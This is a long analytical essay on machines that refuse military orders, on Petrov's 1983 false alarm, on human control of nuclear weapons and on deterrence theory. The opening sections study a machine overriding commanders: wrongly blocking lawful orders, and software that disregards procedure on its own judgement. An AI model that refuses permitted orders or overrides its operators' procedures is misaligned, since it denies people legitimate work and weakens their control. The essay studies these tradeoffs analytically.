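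The legal test of manifest illegality asks soldiers to refuse only plainly unlawful orders, so they should seldom refuse a lawful one, but they will miss many less obvious crimes. Suppose a machine built on that principle received 10 unlawful orders and about 10,000 lawful ones. If it caught half of the unlawful orders and wrongly refused one lawful order in 10,000, it would make 5 correct refusals and 1 wrong one. Grimal and Pollard want their machine to act more like a military lawyer, which would catch more crimes but probably block more lawful orders as well.

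A machine may still be worth having even if 92 per cent of its refusals are wrong. If each unlawful order would kill a family and each wrong refusal only delays a patrol, stopping 9 unlawful orders easily justifies 100 wrong refusals. But if the lawful orders are calls for help from troops about to be overrun, the wrong refusals could kill far more people than the correct ones save.

The machine also has gentler options than refusing outright. The next table compares them for the first example, using invented assumptions about how people react. It assumes that one commander in nine cancels an unlawful order after a warning, and that three in nine do so after a ten-minute delay. It also assumes that an independent reviewer upholds 8 of the 9 correct refusals and overturns 95 of the 100 wrong ones, and that commanders never cancel a lawful order.

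| Response | Unlawful orders stopped | Lawful orders blocked | Lawful orders delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse outright | 9 | 100 | 0 |
| Warn the commander and proceed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay, then let the commander decide | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Refer to an independent reviewer | 8 | 5 | 95 |

Referring the order upward looks best here because the reviewer is careful and independent. At My Lai, the captain commanding the company shot a wounded woman himself, so referring an order to him would have achieved nothing. A military lawyer outside the unit would be a better choice. Waiting for the lawyer's reply is reasonable before a strike on a warehouse, but it is a poor choice when troops are under fire because the reply might take too long.

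Officers may also start to ignore the warnings, as operators might with Arkin's responsibility advisor. If each warning has an 8 per cent chance of being right, there is about a 42 per cent chance that an officer's first ten are all wrong, and that officer might understandably dismiss the eleventh.

It therefore seems sensible to match a machine's response to the stakes and the time available. The machine could refuse an order to shoot prisoners, refer a doubtful strike to a lawyer, and only warn when soldiers are defending themselves.

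### Obedience to an earlier order

Even a machine that refused only unlawful orders might not be disobeying anyone. The army chooses and installs the machine's tests. When the machine blocks a lieutenant's order, it carries out an earlier order from someone more senior, like a private who follows a general's standing instruction. Grimal and Pollard's design fits this description well, because it applies national military manuals and Grimal and Pollard expect each country to adapt the tests to its own practice. They also note that some countries may prefer machines that make sure people follow orders.

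If a machine's refusal doesn't count as real because it was installed, no human refusal counts either, since a soldier's training is installed too. Armies teach recruits the law of war, and the ICRC's training material describes refusing an unlawful order as a higher loyalty to the state and its laws. Thompson said of the massacre, "we're trained better than that".

This reply is right about where refusals come from, but training leaves soldiers more room for judgment than a fixed set of tests leaves a machine. Thompson and Calley served in the same army and acted very differently. Darden thought it harsh to punish men whose training inclined them to obey, yet the law still required Calley to see that he must not kill infants. The German major relied on his own conscience, and the court protected it. Grimal and Pollard partly accept this difference. They list three reasons for refusing an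 order: to prevent a wrong, to follow one's conscience and to avoid harm to oneself. They say that arguably only the first applies to a machine.

A machine that reliably stopped the grenade would have been good enough for the people in the bunker, whoever had programmed it. The source of its refusal matters when leaders want the crime committed. A government could remove a rule against killing prisoners from every machine with one software update. Changing the consciences of thousands of soldiers would usually take longer, though governments have done that too. Grimal and Pollard's principle that national manuals may not weaken international law would help only if the government could not rewrite the software that applies it. Their simple answer to a machine that wrongly disobeys is to reprogram it, and a government could also reprogram one that rightly disobeys.

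Someone outside the army could control the software instead, as companies do when they train language models to refuse certain military requests. The army couldn't then delete the refusals it disliked, but it would have to rely on outsiders to correct the machine's mistakes, including the 100 lawful orders in every 10,000 that it wrongly blocked.

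## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and human control of nuclear launch

A machine that refuses orders would take over a job people have occasionally done. The best-known nuclear example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who reported in September 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. His own accounts are less dramatic than the usual story, and a computer could reproduce much of his reasoning, though people often cite him as proof that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

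### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov ran the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch". Within minutes the system had reported five missiles and the alert had changed to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

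Petrov's job was to evaluate the data and report to warning-system headquarters, which reported to the General Staff. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellites' pictures showed no missiles. Petrov told the BBC that the protocol required him to rely on the computer, and that it treated the operators who had seen nothing as a support service. Less than five minutes after the alert began, he decided that it was false.

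Petrov gave several reasons over the years for judging the alarm false. He had learned that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), he called the satellite system, which he had worked on since the 1970s, "raw". The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because the signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that it could have. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because they could not detect missiles until some minutes after the satellites did. The satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles. According to armscontrol.ru, different clouds reflected the light in turn, which produced one false launch report after another.

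Petrov told the BBC that he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. According to the Washington Post, the alert had gone to the General Staff automatically before he could judge it. Yet many retellings, including the BBC's introduction to its own interview and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, claim that he kept the alert from his superiors.

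It is also doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. After a credible warning, its leaders could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig thinks that more senior officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed instead that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's view seems more likely, because earlier false alarms also reached the General Staff without starting a launch procedure. But he relies mostly on memoirs and interviews, since almost no documents are available.

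It isn't clear that Petrov held back from anything for a moral reason. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said that he "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was", which is a question of fact. He said he had no time to worry that he might start a nuclear war, although a film about that night shows him doing so. When TIME (2017) mentioned heroism to him, he answered, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job." His report did take courage, because confirming the alert would have been safer for him.

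### Thule in 1960 and Arkhipov in 1962

An American radar at Thule, in Greenland, had caused a similar alarm on 5 October 1960. The radar was new, and its computer classified echoes from the rising moon as a large missile attack. Officers at the North American air defence headquarters doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

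Vasily Arkhipov came closer to moral restraint during the Cuban missile crisis than Petrov or the officers who dealt with the Thule alarm, because he was arguing about whether to use a weapon, while they had to decide whether a report was true. On 27 October 1962, American sailors dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped persuade him to surface instead. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

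### The alarm as a problem of inference

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given day was 1 in 100,000, and that the satellites detected 95 per cent of real attacks and raised a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100 million such days, the satellites would detect 950 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

Chance that an alarm is real: 950 ÷ (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

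An officer who knew only this should already think the alarm was probably false. Now suppose that 1 per cent of real attacks and half of all false alarms would show up as only five missiles.

Chance after seeing only five missiles: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 50,000) ≈ 0.02 per cent, or about 1 in 5,300

Both steps follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Any computer can apply it, so a good model could have matched Petrov in this respect.

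A model that used the same formula but wrongly treated each reported launch as independent evidence would have reached the opposite conclusion. The second report would have raised its estimate of the chance of a real attack to about 90 per cent, and the third to almost 100 per cent. All five reports had the same cause, so together they were hardly stronger evidence than one.

Petrov remembered his own odds as 50-50, which is far from 1 in 5,300. To reach 50-50 with the other numbers unchanged, he would have had to believe there was a 1 in 20 chance of an attack that day. Soviet pilots had just shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders seem to have feared a surprise attack. Even so, 1 in 20 seems much too high, and Petrov was probably describing how uncertain he felt. If he did think the chances were even, the evidence alone can't explain his choice, and he must have given some weight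 to the consequences of each possible mistake.

A model's recommendation also depends on those consequences. Suppose missing a real attack is k times as bad as reporting a false one. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 5,300, the model recommends reporting an attack only if k is above about 5,300. If the chance is 50-50, k only has to be above 1. Under the policy Podvig describes, k was fairly low, because Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions and a missed warning would mainly have left them less time to prepare. If a country plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, k is much higher, and an officer with the same evidence has less latitude to dismiss a warning.

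### What the calculation leaves out

The false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 already allows for some distrust of the satellites. Their designers, who were proud that computers assessed the data instead of people, might have claimed 1 in a million. The next table shows how much this rate matters.

| Assumed chance of a false alarm each day | Chance of a real attack after the alarm | Chance after seeing only five missiles |
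|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 if the system is sound, 1 in 100 if it has a hidden flaw, with a 10% chance of a flaw | 0.9% | 0.02% |

In the last row, the model allows for a faulty instrument. The model's builders don't need to foresee that sunlight on clouds could cause a false alarm, but they do need to estimate the chance of flaws that nobody has found yet. The people who know the warning system best may have designed it and trust it too much, although Petrov knew it well and still distrusted it.

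Doubting an alarm is different from breaking the procedure for reporting it. Software can calculate that an alarm is almost certainly false and still report it as real if its instructions require that. Petrov said he had such an instruction and disregarded it. He credited his civilian education for this decision and believed that the career soldiers on his team would have raised the alarm.

He may have underestimated them. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, because the officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. A programmer could allow software to disregard such an order when the evidence of a mistake was strong enough, but the software would still be following its procedure.

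Someone might also refuse to retaliate against a real attack. If Petrov had been certain that the missiles were real, but had reported a false alarm because he did not want his country to kill millions of Americans in return, that would have been moral restraint in the full sense. Nothing suggests that he would have lied in this way. Better inference about whether the attack was real could not have produced such a decision, though a model could recommend it if its objective function counted American lives. But a government that relies on the threat of retaliation has a reason not to build such a model, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

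### Deviations that ended well

Orlando argued in 2026 that people have prevented disasters by deviating from procedure. Petrov and the officers who ignored the mistaken alert order fit this argument.

But people mostly remember the deviations that ended well. Every known warning of a nuclear attack has been false, so a rule of always answering "false alarm" would have been as accurate as the best officer's judgement. Doubting the warnings has been a good policy so far, but we cannot tell from this history whether the people who doubted them would have recognised a real attack.

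Warnings of conventional attacks have sometimes been true. On 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft, and an officer told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, the officer relied more on what he knew of the situation than on a new instrument.

Deviations from procedure can also cause false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar station in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to demonstrate the system to a visiting party official, but didn't tell his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Podvig reports that a command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

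To test Orlando's argument properly, researchers would need to count every time people departed from nuclear procedure, including the times it caused harm. Secrecy makes that impossible for now. A more modest version of the argument seems right. If nobody can depart from a procedure, a good outcome depends on whether the people who wrote it anticipated the situation, and in 1983 they had not anticipated sunlight reflecting off clouds.

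Even an officer's sound decision to depart from procedure may achieve little if superiors ignore it. Cunliffe (2022) asks whether Russia still has officers like Arkhipov and Petrov, and whether their advice would prevail again.

### Promises to keep a person in the decision

Governments have responded to AI by promising to keep a human "in the loop", which means a system cannot act without a person's decision. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the agreement only a starting point. UN secretary-general António Guterres has also said that until countries eliminate nuclear weapons, humans must make any decision to use them.

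In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), an article from Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site that is not a strong source. The nuclear powers reportedly objected that the resolution's vague language could restrict military development.

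Leaders had another opportunity in November 2026, when Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and made no arms-control commitments. At the same gathering, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

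The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Petrov never had to make. A country could replace his entire shift with software and still keep the promise, as long as a president gave the final order. The American commitment, which Vox quotes, also requires human involvement in any step critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. This would probably cover Petrov's job, depending on what counts as critical. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks whether "in the loop" includes the assessment of early warnings, and what the phrase would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT, OpenAI's language model.

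Outsiders do not know how extensively AI is used in nuclear command. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear deterrence, referred Vox's questions to the Department of Defense, which did not respond. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already moving into the intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support that surround nuclear forces.

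Some known projects concern the kind of work Petrov did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans to combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources, and to find connections that analysts might miss.

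### Whether a human veto preserves restraint

A person with the power to stop a launch will use it only if they are willing to doubt the software's output. Automation bias makes such doubt less likely. The experiment with Australian officer cadets found no sign of this bias, but a nuclear commander, unlike the cadets, cannot see the threat directly. In 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both men on board, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that with a modern decision support system, Petrov might have faced dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

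A commander also needs some way to tell good advice from bad. The Irregular Warfare Center points out that Petrov could overrule his console because he understood how the satellite system worked and knew that it could fail. Suppose instead that a system makes 100 recommendations, 5 of them wrong, and gives no reasons that the commander can follow. If the commander rejects 20 at random, on average 1 of those will be wrong, and so will 4 of the 80 that go ahead. The error rate is still 5 per cent, so the commander has reduced the number of actions without making them more reliable.

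An explanation from the software would help only if the commander could check it. An explanation such as "five launches, no visual confirmation, sun low behind the clouds" is useful because the commander can question each part. A statement that the recommendation matches patterns in earlier attacks is much harder to question, especially since there have been no earlier missile attacks of this kind.

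The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements because machines leave them too few chances to practise. A commander who has approved a thousand sound recommendations may still have the authority to reject the next one, but no experience of doing so. Regular exercises with deliberately false alerts could help, but they carry their own risk, as the Soviet radar demonstration showed. In November 1979, somebody mistakenly put exercise tapes into an American warning computer, causing a false alarm. According to an account reproduced by the National Security Archive, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought everyone would be dead in half an hour, so he did not wake his wife.

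Keeping AI out of early warning would also have drawbacks. Agahi describes how software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor. Such a system might have caught the 1983 mistake before any siren sounded. In conventional war, an army that rejects a more accurate tool may kill civilians it could have spared by using it. Human restraint is also unreliable. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* argues that biases and emotions can lower a leader's threshold for escalation. A human veto over the software would not stop a leader who wants to attack when the software advises waiting.

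These are good reasons to use better warning software, but its benefits depend on how people react to it. Suppose new software reduces false alarms from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 day in 10,000. Over thirty years, officers would face about one false alarm instead of eleven. If they believed 1 per cent of the old system's false alarms, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.11. If they trusted the new system more and believed 10 per cent of its false alarms, the expected number would still be 0.11. According to Podvig, the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems helped reduce the danger because operators expected malfunctions.

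The psychologist Paul Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, warns that because AI and our own minds can both deceive us, nuclear war may be inevitable unless countries abolish nuclear weapons. He also supports reducing the risk in the meantime. Even a small yearly risk adds up, though not to certainty. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be about 63 per cent.

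A group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, has proposed two interim measures. Leaders would have more time to judge whether a warning is reliable, and at least two people would take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. More time would help with almost every problem described here, since radars could confirm or contradict the satellites. How much a second person helps depends on what that person can see. If each of two officers would wrongly believe 10 per cent of false alarms, and they judge independently, both will be wrong about only 1 per cent of false alarms. If they read the same summary from the same software, the figure could be close to 10 per cent.

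## Nuclear deterrence and the place of conscience in strategic calculation

More time and a second officer would help leaders judge whether a nuclear attack is real, but would not help them decide what to do if it is. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, and it works only if the enemy thinks the threat may be sincere. This makes restraint dangerous, because an enemy has less reason not to attack if it knows that a government's leaders think it wrong to kill millions of people in return and so would never retaliate.

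### Rapoport's objection to the strategists

Anatol Rapoport, a Russian-born American mathematician, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategic thinking and conscience are incompatible. He was an expert in game theory, which American strategists were applying to nuclear war. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *The Making of a “Science of War and Peace”* (Rangil, 2006) recounts the history of the circle of peace researchers to which Rapoport belonged at the University of Michigan. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote for their journal but was only loosely connected to the group, partly because he thought a sophisticated military policy could serve peace.

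Rapoport objected partly to bad models. According to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, he accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That may roughly fit an all-out war for survival, but in peacetime both countries gain from avoiding annihilation. He also suspected that game theory only looked neutral. The rule that each player in a zero-sum game should ignore what happens to the other is already a moral assumption.

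A strategist could answer these points by building a better model, but Rapoport's comparison to chess is harder to answer that way. "One cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls," he wrote, in a passage Kopelman quotes in *Tit for Tat and Beyond*. A player who sees the pieces that way stops caring who wins. In a longer version on the website Quotewise, which gives no source, Rapoport adds that he does not believe anyone can bring both strategy and conscience into focus.

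If Rapoport's claim is about what people can attend to, it seems too strong for ordinary war. David Deptula, the American general who dropped bombs filled with concrete on missiles parked beside mosques, was thinking about the missiles and the worshippers at once. Nuclear deterrence supports Rapoport's claim better, because a threat to destroy cities uses the people in them as a means of influencing their government.

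The Australian political scientist Arthur Lee Burns, a theorist of deterrence, replied in a review essay, *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?* (Burns, 1965). He considered Rapoport's criticisms of decision theory and strategic thinking more significant than the last part of the book, which pleads for understanding between the superpowers and offers a way of thinking centred on conscience. In the title of a 1970 paper on ethics and deterrence, Burns asked whether a nuclear balance could do without "hostage cities". A strategist who asks this is letting conscience affect which targets a country threatens, and so is at least trying to do what Rapoport thought impossible.

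### Conscience as a number

Many game theorists would answer Rapoport that conscience belongs in the payoffs, the numbers that describe how good each outcome is for a player. On the usual view, which the New York Review quotes from a textbook by Morton Davis, players bring their own moral principles and ask the theory only for a strategy that suits them.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy. In a version about weapons, two countries each decide whether to arm or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

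| Our choice | The other country holds back | The other country arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Arm | 4 | 2 |
| Arm, with 2 subtracted for conscience | 2 | 0 |

Without conscience, arming is each country's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the other country does. A country that arms gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the other arms. Both countries therefore arm and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

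If our government thinks it wrong to build the weapons, we can represent that judgment by subtracting 2 points from each payoff for arming. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other side does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0.

The 2-point deduction also explains very little. Arming gains exactly 1 point in either column, so any deduction above 1 gives the same result. The 2 points could stand for something other than conscience, such as the price of the weapons or the fear of sanctions, like the deduction for scarce bombs at the apartment building. A large enough gain would also outweigh them, as it would any fixed penalty. If arming alone became worth 10 points instead of 4, the country would want to arm whenever it expected the other to hold back.

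Conscience could also enter the calculation through concern for the people on the other side. A government might add a fraction of their payoff to its own, and holding back then dominates arming if the fraction is above one half. For example, if the other country holds back and the fraction is 0.6, holding back is worth 3 + (0.6 × 3) = 4.8 and arming is worth 4 + (0.6 × 1) = 4.6. Unlike the fixed deduction, this concern would no longer count against arming if the government's weapons stopped harming anyone.

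The government might instead think that arming is wrong only when it takes advantage of a country that holds back. We would then subtract 2 from the 4 and leave the other payoffs alone. Neither choice would dominate, because holding back is better if the other country holds back (3 against 2) and arming is better if it arms (2 against 1). Sen called this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is assured that the other will too. With these numbers, our government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. This conditional scruple seems closer than an unconditional one to how most governments talk about disarmament.

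A country with an unconditional scruple does badly if the other side lacks it. The other country arms and gets 4, while ours gets 1, the worst material result in the table. Rapoport and Albert Chammah observed something similar in experiments in which pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for money 300 times. More than half of the pairs of men had settled into cooperation by the end. But in some runs one player kept cooperating while the other kept taking advantage, and these cooperating "martyrs" failed to convert their partners about two and a half times as often as they succeeded. The students were playing for a few cents, so the result is weak evidence of how governments would behave with nuclear weapons, but it illustrates the risk.

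Someone also has to set the number that represents scruples. Players in a laboratory game bring their own scruples, but in a government the president, a planning staff or a programmer might set the number, and they may disagree. The other country cannot see the number and has to guess it from speeches and budgets, but a government without scruples could produce the same speeches and budgets.

### Sen on commitment and the act of choosing

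Amartya Sen accepted that numbers can reproduce moral choices, but he thought economists misread those numbers. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill, and you try to stop it to feel better, you are acting from sympathy. If hearing about it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an act they believe is worse for them than an available alternative.

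A country that holds back while its rival arms may be sacrificing its own welfare for the sake of conscience. It accepts a payoff of 1 when arming would have given it 2. If the model represents conscience by deducting 2 from the payoff for arming, that payoff falls to 0 and holding back appears to be a gain. If an economist then calls the adjusted payoff the country's welfare, the description no longer shows the sacrifice, although the country is just as exposed as before.

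Commitment of this sort is compatible with the consistency axioms of choice theory. These require, among other things, that a person can compare any two options (completeness) and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). A country that always holds back satisfies both, but it violates the further assumption, common in economics, that people choose whatever is best for themselves.

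Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) describes choices that break a consistency axiom. In one example, a polite guest won't take the last apple from a bowl but will take an apple if there are two. In a military version, a sergeant chooses her guard post before her soldiers choose theirs, and she thinks it wrong to take the safest one. The three posts are a bunker, a wall and a gate, with safety scores of 3, 2 and 1.

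- From the bunker, the wall and the gate, she chooses the wall.
- If a shell has destroyed the bunker, she chooses the gate, because the wall is now the safest post.

The sergeant does not seem confused, but she breaks contraction consistency, the axiom that the best option on a long list must still be the best when other options are removed. No fixed ranking of the three posts fits her behaviour, since she picks the wall over the gate on one list and the gate over the wall on the other. Brown's rule of accepting anything that does at least 80 per cent as well as the best broke a similar condition.

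Her choice also depends on who is choosing. If the captain assigned her to the bunker, she would go there without guilt. In a similar example from Sen, a party guest may be happy to be offered the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it. Both examples violate the assumption that an option's value depends only on its outcome, because the same person ends up in the same place whether she chooses it or is given it.

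Sen argued that such people can still be described as maximising, in either of two ways. The ranking can vary with the list of options and the person choosing, so that the sergeant has one ranking for three posts and another for two. Alternatively, she first removes the options she thinks she must not take, then picks the best of the rest. She crosses off the safest post and takes the safest one left, which is the wall when there are three posts and the gate when there are two. Sen also allowed for people who can't compare two options, so that their ranking is incomplete. They can still maximise in his sense by choosing something that no other option beats, even if it isn't at least as good as every other option.

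Describing the options more fully could rescue the axiom, but if any change in the circumstances creates a new option, no choice could ever break the axiom, and we could no longer use it to predict what the sergeant will choose next. She would never have reversed herself, for example, if "the wall, leaving the bunker for someone else" and "the wall, as the safest post" counted as different options.

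Sen's argument shows that a fixed table of scores for posts, or for targets, can leave out this kind of restraint, not that software is incapable of it. A programmer could write the sergeant's rule in a few lines, but the software would also need data on what else was on the list and who had made the choice, and a person would have to specify that these facts matter.

### Intending to retaliate

A country that declines to strike back after a nuclear attack accepts a far greater disadvantage than the sergeant, who gives up a little safety. Deterrence requires such a country to be ready to retaliate, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka thought this led to a paradox.

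In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka considers a country that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill a vast number of innocent people and achieve nothing. But forming the intention is likely to save millions of lives. Kavka concludes that it may be right to intend to do something that would be wrong to do.

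In an invented example, a government that counts deaths on both sides values peace at 0, an attack without retaliation at −100, and an attack followed by retaliation at −150. The chance of an attack is 20 per cent if the government has no sincere intention to retaliate and 2 per cent if it does.

No intention to retaliate: 0.20 × −100 = −20

Sincere intention to retaliate: 0.02 × −150 = −3

The intention is clearly better. Once an attack has happened, however, holding back (−100) is better for the government than retaliating (−150).

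Most people believe that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it. Someone who plans a murder is already at fault, even if the victim moves away before he can commit it. Kavka replied that this principle fails for some conditional intentions, such as a government's intention to retaliate if it suffers a nuclear attack. The murderer hopes for a chance to act, whereas the government forms its intention only to prevent the attack that would lead it to retaliate. Most of the intention's effects come from the enemy knowing about it rather than from the retaliation itself.

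Bluffing would be better still if the enemy believed the threat, with an expected value of 0.02 × −100 = −2. Kavka's paradox therefore depends on the bluff being likely to fail. That is plausible for a large nuclear force, because thousands of people know how it trains and what orders it has, though a president's private intentions are easier to hide.

A moral leader may also be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Kavka later illustrated this with a puzzle in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You would drink it the next afternoon, but you get the money whether or not you do. Since you know you will have no reason to drink it by then, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Similarly, leaders who know they would have overwhelming reasons not to retaliate may not be able to intend it unless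 they first make themselves worse people. Kavka accepted the odd conclusion that it could be right for them to try.

David Gauthier rejected separating the intention from the act. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that a rational person assesses the whole policy, including the chance of having to carry out the threat. In the example, the policy of retaliating scores −3 and the alternative −20. If adopting the policy was rational, Gauthier thought, then following it after an attack is rational too, although retaliating then makes things worse. The policy allowed for a 2 per cent chance of failure from the start, so a leader who refuses to retaliate has learned nothing new.

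Gauthier's argument is mainly about rationality, and it is difficult to accept as a guide to morality. The benefit of threatening retaliation is that it can prevent an attack. Once an attack has happened, that benefit is gone, and the only thing left to decide is whether many more people die. Derek Parfit argued more convincingly that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally later, but that the later act is still irrational. On that view, a government might have good reason to ensure that somebody would retaliate, and the person at the controls would still have good reason not to.

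### How much doubt deterrence can survive

Kavka and Gauthier mostly discuss a government that either intends to retaliate or doesn't. An attacker usually has to work with a probability. Suppose that an attack would gain the attacker 10 points and that retaliation would cost it 100, so an attack followed by retaliation leaves it 90 points worse off. If p is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of attacking is:

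(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−90) = 10 − 100p

This is positive when p is below 10 per cent, so the attacker is deterred only if it thinks retaliation is more likely than that. If the attacker knows that a machine will refuse every order to retaliate, p is zero, so attacking is worth the full 10 points and the attacker is not deterred.

By the same formula, a country's leaders can be unwilling in conscience to retaliate and still deter an attack, as long as the enemy is unsure of this. Even if the enemy thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that they would refuse, the remaining 15 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. In the United Kingdom, each prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister could write "do not retaliate"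 without weakening deterrence, because nobody else would know what the letters said.

Publicly ruling out the use of nuclear weapons is different from privately deciding against it. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, said that he would not use them as prime minister. The head of the armed forces said on television that it would worry him if someone with that view came to power. The military chief's concern makes sense on this model, though an enemy might also wonder whether Corbyn would change his mind after an attack.

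Software could hold a secret instruction too, but engineers would have to write, test and maintain it, so it would probably be harder to keep secret than a sealed letter. The designers could also publish a rule under which the machine retaliates at random in 15 per cent of cases. This resembles what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. It would deter this attacker and usually spare the other country's population, but in those 15 per cent of cases the machine would still kill them for no purpose.

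These results depend on the stakes. An attacker with 50 points to gain and the same 100 to lose from retaliation would have to think retaliation more than 50 per cent likely to be deterred. The model also assumes that attackers calculate, which panicked leaders may not do.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

A country that fears a surprise attack on its capital has another reason to worry about p. The enemy may expect no retaliation if the first missiles would kill everyone who can order it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could still strike back.

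*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) adds that there were three officers, who would launch small command rockets. These would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all the remaining Soviet missiles. Some reports suggest that the system is still in place.

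Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic, and the three officers could in principle have refused. Deterrence could have worked even if they were quite likely to do so. If all three had to agree, and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of complying, the chance of retaliation would be 12.5 per cent (0.5³), which is still above the threshold for the attacker with 10 to gain. In reality their decisions would not have been independent, because they would have talked to each other, and officers chosen for such a post were probably more than 50 per cent likely to obey.

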